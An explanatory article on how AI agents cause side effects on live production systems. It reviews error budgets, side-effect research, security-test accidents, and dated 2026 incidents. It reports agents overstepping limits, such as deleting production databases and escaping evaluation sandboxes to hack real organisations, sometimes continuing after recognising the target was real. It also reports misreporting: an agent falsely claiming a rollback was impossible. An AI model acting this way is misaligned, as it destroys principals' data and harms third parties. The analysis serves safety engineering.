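# Limiting side effects when autonomous agents act on live production systems

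## Live systems, agents and side effects

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, hit a mismatched credential during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the company's live customer database. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

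A side effect, in this field, is a change that an agent causes, that its task did not require, and that its principal (the person or organisation it works for) did not want. Engineers who run computer services have always had to guard against such changes by colleagues and by scripts. They now have to guard against them by AI systems, because companies have begun to sell and use agents for exactly this work. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing division, put its DevOps Agent on general release on 31 March 2026 as a product that resolves incidents in running applications. At Google, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe an agent that has run across thousands of incidents in the company's own systems. (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's name for the job of keeping services up.)

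### Production, staging and the commands that reach them

A production system is a computer system that real users or physical processes currently depend on, such as a booking website and the database behind it. Developers also keep copies that nobody depends on. One such copy, a staging environment, imitates production closely enough for a team to rehearse a change there, usually with invented data. If the change breaks the staging environment, the team can rebuild it without affecting customers.

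Production and staging differ mostly in configuration, with separate accounts, passwords and labels. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, the hosting company that held the PocketOS database. He points out that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even where the systems treat them alike, and that an agent often doesn't know this or has it wrong.

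An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another. Cloud hosting made APIs the ordinary way to run infrastructure. To get a new server or a bigger disk, an engineer types a command or a script sends a request over the internet, and the provider's software carries it out. The request includes a token, a string of characters that proves authority over the account. The PocketOS deletion was a one-line request containing a token, the name of an operation and the identifier of a volume. Railway's software accepted the token and ran the operation, as it would have for a person at a keyboard or an automated deployment script. Railway later recovered the data.

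The text of a command is a poor guide to its effect, since a request to delete an empty test disk is about as long as a request to delete a company's records. The effect also depends on timing. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) gives the example of returning a program to its previous version, which is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration. A list of permitted commands meant to make agents safe has to account for timing, because a command that belongs on the list now can be unsafe a few minutes later.

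### Outages and error budgets

An outage is a period in which a production system fails to do its work for some or all of its users. The simplest way to measure one is by how long it lasts. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service with a target of 99.99% availability may be down for up to 52.56 minutes a year. But a service that runs in many places is rarely down in all of them, so Google counts failed requests instead. With the same target, a system that receives 2.5 million requests a day may fail up to 250 of them.

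Two faults can cause the same number of errors but very different amounts of harm. Google gives the example of an address-book application in which one fault sometimes stops profile pictures from loading and another shows a user somebody else's private contacts. In the second case, the right response may be to take the whole service down until engineers have found the cause. A constraint that protected only uptime would hinder that response.

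The people responsible for a service write down their reliability target as a service-level objective (SLO), for example that 99.9% of requests succeed over a set period. The error budget is 100% minus the objective.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a second and aims to serve 99.9% of them successfully over 30 days. It receives 25.92 billion requests in that time, so its error budget is about 25.9 million failed requests. If every request fails, the budget lasts about 43 minutes. If a fault affects only 1% of requests, the budget lasts three days. In practice, limiting an agent's damage mostly means limiting the share of traffic that a mistake affects and how long the mistake continues.

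Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives several reasons for allowing some failure. Redundant parts sometimes fail together whatever the engineers do. Customers reach the service through networks and devices that also fail, so they would not notice perfect reliability. Change is the number one source of outages, so a team with a 100% target could never safely install a security patch or a new feature. The error budget makes this trade-off between reliability and change explicit. It also gives a reason to treat the same action differently from one day to the next. Papapanagiotou and colleagues include the state of the error budget, the time of day and any other incident in progress in the risk check that Google runs on every action an agent proposes. Steering traffic away from one cluster of machines may be low-risk on a quiet night and high-risk at a regional peak.

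Counting failed requests is a poor way to detect lost data. In the worked example in *Implementing SLOs*, a request counts as failed only if the response has a server error code, and every other response counts as a success. If an agent emptied a booking service's database, the service could still score perfectly by this measure, because replies saying that no reservation exists would count as successes. Google has a separate measure for durability, the proportion of stored records that a user can read back, but it can also hide a serious loss. If a service holds a billion records from ten years and today's are missing, nearly all of its records are still readable, but a user who needs today's can't get them.

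### Agents that probe and agents that modify

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that issues commands in a loop. Software around the model runs each command and returns the output as text, and the model produces the next command from everything it has read so far. Google's AI Operator, the agent described in *AI in SRE*, works this way. When an alert starts it, the agent runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a probable cause and selects a remedy. A human reviews the remedy if the operation is critical, and the agent carries it out alone if the incident is minor. The agent then waits for a set period. The loop ends if the alert clears; otherwise, the agent investigates again and forms a new plan.

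Nobody can read an agent's whole sequence of commands in advance, as they could with an ordinary script, because the sequence does not exist yet. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated outage in which the agent first recommends a restart, which the engineer approves but which fails. The agent then finds that only this job is failing and that others on the same cluster are healthy. On the engineer's instruction, it searches the recent changes and traces the fault to a configuration error in under two minutes. The engineer could not have approved this whole path at the start, but he did approve the restart, the step that would have changed the live system, when the agent proposed it.

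Some agents only probe a system by reading logs, querying measurements or scanning a network for weaknesses, and then report what they find. Others modify the system, which requires write access, meaning permission to change its state. Google separates the two in its own tools. AI Alert, a read-only agent, gathers context about an alarm, typically within about two minutes, while AI Operator can act.

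Reading stored measurements is about as harmless as computing gets. Probing a running application is another matter, for several reasons:

- Every request costs the target some work, and a scanner sends many of them. A system close to its capacity can slow down or fall over under questions alone.
- Many requests do something. A tester who wants to know whether a sign-up form is vulnerable has to submit it, and the application may then create an account, send an email or reserve stock.
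- Proving that a weakness is real usually means using it. If a web form passes commands straight to the database, the tester has to pass one, and the choice of command decides what happens next.

AWS sells a penetration-testing agent, which attacks a customer's application with permission to find its weaknesses. The agent is instructed to use the mildest proof available, such as reading a database's version number where a real attacker might delete a table, and fixed limits cap the load it can create. AWS still warns that the agent may interact with an application's business logic in unintended ways, and it offers no preview of the agent's plan because the plan develops as the agent explores. The AWS best-practice page lists data deletion and service disruption among the possible results of testing in production, and advises customers to test a copy instead. This advice is more persuasive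 because AWS has a commercial incentive to call its product safe for live use.

An agent can also go from probing a system to modifying it because nothing prevents it. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported asking the platform's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. By this account, the agent deleted the database, set up a new one and left an empty disk. The report is a single forum post with no technical detail, but it illustrates why an agent with write access should be classed as a modifier for safety purposes, whatever its user asked for.

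### The side-effects problem

AI safety researchers described the general form of this problem before language-model agents existed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the shortest path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and keeping it intact earns nothing. They wrote that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

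A designer can subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but a room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every object the robot might damage. The designer's intent is closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is relatively easy to write down because the designer has been thinking about the task, but the environment part is hard because it has to cover everything else that could happen.

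Four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, make the problem precise. The *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, including which servers are running, what every database contains and how much traffic is arriving. An *action* is anything the agent can do in one step, such as issuing one command. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, which the designer uses to specify the task. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The usual models also include a discount factor, a number slightly below one that makes a reward worth less the more steps the agent takes to reach it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds an action that does nothing, which has the same effect as switching the agent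 off for a step.

Suppose an agent has to repair a failed login between an application and its database. It receives a reward of 1 when the login works and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. A careful repair takes five commands and is worth 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 0.951. Deleting the database and creating an empty one with a fresh password takes two commands and is worth about 0.980. The best policy under this reward is to delete the database, however many records it holds, because the reward doesn't depend on them. If the designer adds a penalty for deletion, the best policy becomes the next shortcut, perhaps switching off the password check.

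A flat ban on destruction is too strict, because some tasks require it. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which a cook can't make without breaking eggs. Similarly, an agent that removes a computer virus may have to delete infected files, but it should leave the others alone. Whether a deletion is a side effect depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the deletion alone.

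Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. This reasoning fits production systems well, since somebody chose most of their settings. But it holds only on average, and Lindner and colleagues note that some impact is neutral or good. Operators also usually call in an agent because something is already wrong.

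This analysis fits present-day agents loosely in one respect, because a company that deploys a coding agent gives it written instructions rather than a reward function, and a language model interprets them with much of the common sense that the box-moving robot lacked. Still, an instruction to fix the login doesn't mention the backups, and whether the agent correctly infers how to treat them depends on the model and may vary from one run to the next. A better objective also would not prevent every accident. Lindner and colleagues analyze only side effects that would remain even if the agent found the best possible policy for its reward. An agent that mistakes a production disk for a test copy may have the same goals as its principal, so preventing the accident requires better information or a barrier that blocks the action.

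### Where constraints meet an action

The obstacles come from three bodies of work. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately break live systems, under strict limits, to learn how they fail. Security testing has produced records of authorised tests that broke the systems being tested, including which precautions the testers had or lacked. AI safety research has produced impact penalties, which lower an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world, and safe exploration methods, which keep damage below a limit while an agent learns by trial and error.

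Before an action runs, permissions determine whether the agent can issue it, a dry run can show what it would change, and a person may have to approve it. While it runs, engineers can limit it to a small share of users and stop it when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Afterwards, they can restore the system to a recorded earlier state or, if that state is gone, offset the damage with a new action. The agent's objective affects which actions it proposes, before any of these controls apply.

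## Security tests that broke the systems they examined

Security testers probe live systems with the owner's permission, and some tests have stopped those systems from working. The most striking accounts involve industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, pipelines and power grids. Duggan (2005) described three such accidents in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

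### Three accidents in control systems

Two of the accidents began with a ping sweep. A ping is a short message that prompts a device to reply, and a sweep sends one to every address in a range to find which devices are there. On an office network, this is one of the least disruptive tests.

In the first accident, testers ran a ping sweep on a live network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm, whose controller was in standby, started up and swung through 180 degrees. A person was in the room but outside the arm's reach. Duggan doesn't record what the testers were thinking, but since they ran the sweep with someone near the machinery, they presumably assumed that a ping couldn't move anything and that a machine in standby would stay still.

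The second sweep was done to inventory the devices on a chip factory's process-control network, not to test security. It hung a system that controlled the making of integrated circuits, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs that become chips. Whoever ordered the inventory seems to have thought of it as read-only.

The third accident happened at a gas utility that had hired a consulting company to test its corporate IT network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected directly to the control system, and their test locked that system up. The utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours. Duggan calls the consultants careless but doesn't specify what they sent. The utility had apparently relied on them to stay within the office part of the network, and they had apparently assumed that everything they could reach was office equipment.

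A ping is designed to be harmless, so the fault in the first two cases lay in the software that received it. A gentler way of counting devices would have saved the wafers. The gas utility had a different problem. The same test might have been ordinary on the systems the consultants had come to examine, so the utility needed a barrier between its networks.

Duggan gives no company, site, date or source for any of the three stories, so nobody can check them or tell from them how often such accidents happen. The robotic arm story is the weakest evidence, because it shows only that the arm moved during the sweep, and the arm could have moved for another reason. The stories are still believable, because the weaknesses that could cause such accidents exist whether or not the stories are true. In a much better documented case, AI agents overloaded a software service inside OpenAI in July 2026, and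 the company itself published the date and the cause.

### How a harmless-looking test does damage

Control systems stay in service much longer than office computers, so their processors are often generations out of date and easy to overload. According to Duggan, most of these systems also have fragile network software. A controller may exchange the same few kinds of message with the same few machines for years, so an error in how it handles any other kind can go unnoticed until a scanner sends one.

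A scan can also disrupt a system through the volume of traffic it sends. Suppose a controller sits at the end of an old line that carries 9,600 bits a second. A 64-byte probe is 512 bits, so the line can carry fewer than 19 probes a second even with no other traffic. A scan of 1,000 ports (the numbered entry points through which a device accepts connections) would fill the line for about 53 seconds, delaying or losing the plant's own measurements and commands. Modern networks have far more capacity, but scans of them are also far bigger. Trying 1,000 ports on each of 8,000 machines takes eight million probes. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, warn that large scans can degrade critical services much as a denial-of-service attack does, which floods a service with traffic until it stops responding.

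Security tests that involve guessing passwords can lock employees out. Many organisations block an account after a handful of wrong guesses to stop intruders. A tester who tries ten common passwords on each of 500 accounts may lock out 500 employees without getting into any of the accounts.

Even a mild security test can change data. For example, a tester might enter a condition that is always true in a web form to see whether the page returns more records than it should. On a search page, this produces a long list. If the application uses the same text to choose which records to update or delete, the condition selects all of them. The tester often can't tell from the outside which kind of command the form runs. Lin and colleagues list data loss as a known risk of this technique.

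An exploit is input that uses a flaw in a program to gain control of it, but it can crash the program instead. Many exploits overwrite part of a program's memory with data prepared for one version. On a slightly different version, the data land in the wrong place and the program stops. Even a successful exploit may interrupt the service. Lin and colleagues allowed their human testers to restart machines or services when an exploit required it, and asked them to call the university if a service didn't come back.

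### Rules of engagement

Testers and owners deal with these hazards by agreeing on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the US standards agency, describes as "detailed guidelines and constraints established before the start of a security test". Its general guide to security testing, SP 800-115, includes a template. According to Rolling Thunder Security's summary of the guide, planning has to establish which systems are in scope and which are off limits, obtain the owner's written authorisation, and set a time that suits the operations staff.

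NIST has a separate guide, SP 800-82, for operational technology, its term for computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The third revision, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), extended the guide beyond industrial control systems. NIST began a fourth revision in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

The table below matches the usual rules with the causes they address.

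| Rule | Example | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lin and colleagues listed the permitted blocks of addresses and ruled out everything else, including outside vendors and cloud providers | Tests that stray onto fragile or unrelated systems, as at the gas utility |
| Excluded techniques | No deleting data and no denial of service | Input that writes data, scan load |
| Timing | Operations staff agree to the hours | Scan load at busy times, and crashes when nobody is there to repair them |
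| Passive discovery | The tester reads existing network records and sends no probes | Fragile network software, slow networks |
| Test copies | The tester scans a duplicate or development system | Exploits that crash their target, fragile software, input that writes data |
| Contacts | Operators know about the test and stand by, including people who can run the plant by hand | Any of the causes, by shortening the outage |
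| Stop procedures | An observer can end the test at once | Scan load, lockouts and other damage that builds up over time |

Passive discovery protects fragile equipment best because it adds no traffic to the network. Duggan offers substitutes for each standard step of a test. To find devices, a tester can read the tables in which switches and routers record their connections, follow the cables by hand, or listen to traffic already passing. To find out which services a machine runs, the tester can log in and list them. To find weaknesses, the tester can look up each program's version number in a public catalogue of known flaws.

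Duggan thinks that such methods recover most of the information, perhaps all of it, with a little more work. That may be optimistic, because a device that sends nothing during the listening period won't show up, and a version number isn't enough to tell whether anyone could exploit the flaw in that installation. Testing a copy can show whether the flaw is exploitable if the copy has the same old hardware and software as the plant.

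Defining a test's scope does little by itself to keep testers within it. The gas utility hired consultants to test its corporate network, but they went beyond it. Duggan would prefer to separate control systems from other networks completely, but he concedes that this is often impractical because managers need plant data almost immediately. He accepts controlled data exchanges with no direct connection instead. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to issue credentials that work only within the scope, so that staying inside it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions.

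### AI testers on a live university network

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, applied rules of this kind to AI agents. They had ten security professionals and several agents look for weaknesses in the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, which staff and students used every day, in 12 subnets, or blocks of network addresses. Each participant had an account with a student's permissions. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at once in this study. The better of its two versions found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, behind one professional.

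A member of the research team watched each agent session live. The observers were computer science students with security experience, and the university's IT department had trained them for the job. They could end a session by killing the agent's process, shutting down the machine it ran on, or cutting that machine's network connection. Meanwhile, someone in the IT department monitored the network's logs.

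The researchers also decided in advance to count as unsafe any action that could cause denial of service, permanent data loss or corruption, account lockouts or outages, and any attempt to deceive people into giving access. Two ARTEMIS modules were also meant to prevent unsafe behavior. One wrote each sub-agent's instructions with the scope in mind, and the other checked that each reported weakness was within scope. No agent left the scope, and the observers saw nothing unsafe.

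This is good but limited evidence that agents can test a live network without breaking it while people watch them closely. In the main comparison, agents reported weaknesses in only five runs. Two other agents refused the task and one stalled early. If one run in four went wrong, five runs would still all be clean about 24% of the time.

The IT staff also knew about the test and manually approved some actions that the university's defences would otherwise have blocked. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much less capable than the models of late 2026. Because nothing went wrong, the study did not test whether a student watching several sub-agents at once could have stopped a bad command in time, and it provides even less evidence about agents that nobody is watching.

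### Evaluations that reached real organisations

AI companies test how well a model can attack computer systems before they release it. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers often switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version, to measure everything the model can do. Since the target is a simulation, the most important precaution is the boundary around it. In 2026 that boundary failed for models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

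For Anthropic, Meta and Google, the failure occurred in tests run with the same contractor, Irregular, whose test machines were connected to the internet when they should not have been. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. This gave Claude a reason to treat a real system as part of the exercise when it came across one.

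In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was obscure. The instructions gave the intended target's internal addresses, and in nearly every run the model kept to them. In a handful of runs, usually after hundreds of steps, it went to the real site. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That rarity helps explain why nobody noticed, as does the suspicious activity that normally fills the logs of a hacking test.

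Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude gained access to real organisations. Four involved the same organisation, where Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth, software Claude had put online ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. In the sixth, Claude couldn't reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

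The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs against the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on, then returned to the view that the target was simulated. The newest model, an internal research version, stopped. Anthropic considers this pattern hopeful but tentative, because it rests on three uncontrolled cases. It also thinks Claude would probably never have gone online if the instructions had clearly listed the systems in scope. A human tester would expect that list before starting work.

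Less is public about Meta's case. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote in a letter about the incident that Meta disclosed it on 5 August and that the model was Muse Spark 1.1. Meta said in a statement carried by The News that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service.

Google's three cases happened in May, and the company confirmed them on 18 September. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company again shared its name with a real one, and that the model stopped once it had identified its targets as real. Irregular confirmed that the cause was the same as in the other companies' cases. A source told Axios, Sabin's outlet, that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so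 each side had different expectations of how the tests would run. As at the gas utility, the people responsible for the test had not accounted for its connection to the outside.

OpenAI had blocked its test machines from accessing the internet directly. They installed software through one shared internal service, Artifactory, which was connected to the internet, so the whole boundary depended on one piece of third-party software. In a first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

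OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not understand the wider problem, so they repaired the service and restarted the evaluations. Agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. A stop procedure can be very slow if someone must first understand the whole incident, which is one argument for automatic abort conditions.

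The difficulty of the test also contributed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches as they worked longer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. They had not told the agents to leave outside targets alone. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer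 rejected it.

These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the 28th, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. At AISI's rate of about 8%, five runs would all pass without incident roughly 65% of the time. The lack of incidents at the university is therefore compatible with a rate like AISI's, although the models and conditions were different.

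### What the incidents disrupted

The clearest case of a disrupted service was inside OpenAI, where sustained heavy activity by agents made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. The company had rebuilt it by 8 July. The service failed under load, as an old controller can when a scanner overwhelms it. Agents had begun misusing Artifactory during training runs in May, so the outage wasn't purely a security-testing accident. OpenAI states that the events did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. It describes deep access to Hugging Face's production systems but no outage there.

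Anthropic reports that its models accessed credentials and data at the organisations they reached, and mentions no interruption of service. Google's model retrieved no information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Meta's model may have gone further. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model changed the hacked company's internal systems. Even if those changes interrupted nothing, they were side effects that somebody would have had to find and reverse.

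The small number of outages is only mildly reassuring, because a model can find a flag without causing one, and a service can run normally while an intruder reads its database. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not detected the activity when the company contacted them.

The 2026 record is far better evidence than the Sandia anecdotes because it has dates, counts and named AI companies, but it depends on what those companies choose to publish. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of its cases at the end of July and felt they did not require public disclosure. Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, notes that Google confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Most of the affected organisations remain anonymous, like the gas utility in the Sandia anecdotes.

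Agents have also probed outside systems without being asked to test security. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays findings by the research lab Transluce about OpenAI agents that were collecting data from websites. When the agents had trouble getting the data, they tried hacking techniques on an Australian government health site, a university's digital library and a public statistics site. Transluce found only a few such probes and no evidence that any worked. Rules of engagement would not have covered these agents, because their operators had given them an ordinary data-collection job.

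## Outages caused by AI agents with write access

The agents in the next four incidents were doing ordinary development work on systems their users had let them change, unlike the agents that strayed out of security tests, which had been instructed to break into something. In three of the incidents, the owner of the lost data wrote a public account. Information about the fourth, at Amazon, comes from anonymous employees and the company, who disagree about the cause.

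### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days building a front end for a database of business contacts using Replit, a service that hosts applications and provides an AI agent to write them. At one point Lemkin declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also required the agent to show every proposed change before making it.

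During the freeze, the agent reported that the database appeared empty and ran `npm run db:push` without asking. In many projects this command changes a database to match the structure defined in the code, which can involve dropping tables. The database lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent later wrote that it had panicked. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model generates explanations of its past behaviour in the same way as any other text, and other statements by this agent about the incident were false.

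The agent could do this because Replit then used a single database for previewing, testing and live use, and the agent could write to it during development. SaaStr admits it never suspected this. It also found that Replit could not enforce a freeze, so Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the data was recovered. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, whereas a Fast Company article, quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. According to heise, Lemkin described the app as a demo that held real data, so the harm was smaller than if a working company had lost its database. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the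 deletion to 18 July, which is also the date of Lemkin's post about it. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. In their account, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon's analysis of the outage is internal, and the public accounts don't identify the problem Kiro was meant to solve.

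Amazon published a rebuttal in February 2026, soon after the newspaper's story, attributing the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the outage was brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro, by default, requests authorisation before acting.

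The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Several Amazon employees told the newspaper that it involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. One senior employee described at least two production outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". A Reuters story carried by The Standard dates both to December, but The Decoder dates only the Kiro outage. In its rebuttal, Amazon called it "entirely false" that a second event "impacted AWS", wording that doesn't deny that an incident occurred. Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the disagreement may be about whether an internal failure counts as an AWS outage.

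The dispute over Kiro is mainly about whether the fault lay in the agent's choice or in the access it had. If the access was at fault, Amazon can correct its roles and leave Kiro as it is, because the same role would have been dangerous whoever held it. Correcting the roles won't be enough if the agent chose badly. Some agents need permission to delete environments for legitimate work, and an agent that deletes them too readily will eventually cause an outage without exceeding its permissions.

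Amazon's explanation is probably correct but incomplete. A narrow enough role would have stopped the deletion, but someone or something also had to order it. Amazon says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, but that doesn't make it equally likely. Deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible way to repair a test environment, but an engineer with the same excessive role might have worked for years without trying it on a live one. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but to show that they aren't, it would have to compare mistake rates with and without those tools.

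Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access. This addresses both explanations, because a reviewer can object to a bad plan as well as to an excessive permission. According to the Financial Times, changes like those in the two incidents normally needed a second person's approval, but Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, and neither incident involved a second approval.

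In March 2026 there was a similar dispute over failures of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the phrase was removed before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Removing the tool's write access would not have prevented this failure, because the engineer acted on the advice.

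### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* is the most detailed of the four accounts. Alexey Grigorev, who runs data courses under the name DataTalks.Club, published it as alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his infrastructure with Terraform, which builds servers and databases from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put them in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

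The deletion happened in four steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the course platform and began to build everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the operation and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent was doing this, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
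4. The agent reported that it could not finish the job in the same way. It announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this made sense and let it continue.

The command deleted the database, the network and the load balancers of a platform that held two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automatic snapshots, so Grigorev couldn't find a backup.

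Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but this leaves out part of the sequence. The missing state file caused only the duplicates. The deletion reached the live platform because the old file had replaced the newer one. With the newer file in place, the same command would have removed just the duplicates, as Grigorev wanted. He was watching and could have stopped the agent, but its message didn't mention which state file the command would use.

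Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS staff then found a snapshot he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. He wrote that the incident was his own fault, and he now runs every destructive command himself. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

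### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, where deleting a storage volume would ordinarily have been harmless. It needed a token to delete a volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave control over everything else in the account, including live volumes. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

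Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab responds that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but he concedes that the company made the broadest kind the easiest to create. The narrower tokens he describes don't limit which actions are allowed within that project or environment. Railway limits actions only through a separate sign-in method designed for outside apps. A token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to the live environment, so it might have been able to delete the volume even if it had been limited to that environment.

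The deletion happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April, a date also given on the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Reports of what the company lost differ because some date from before the recovery. Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still describes "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The 30-hour figure probably comes from the time between the deletion and Crane's post. On 27 April he announced that Railway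 had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware describes it as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also states that PocketOS has all its data back.

The two sides also describe the backups differently. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one request deleted both. Abdelwahab writes that the request made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. Other customers may not be able to count on those copies. After Railway published its account, a customer who had accidentally wiped a live database asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad). A reply on the company's forum said that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

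### Two collections of failures

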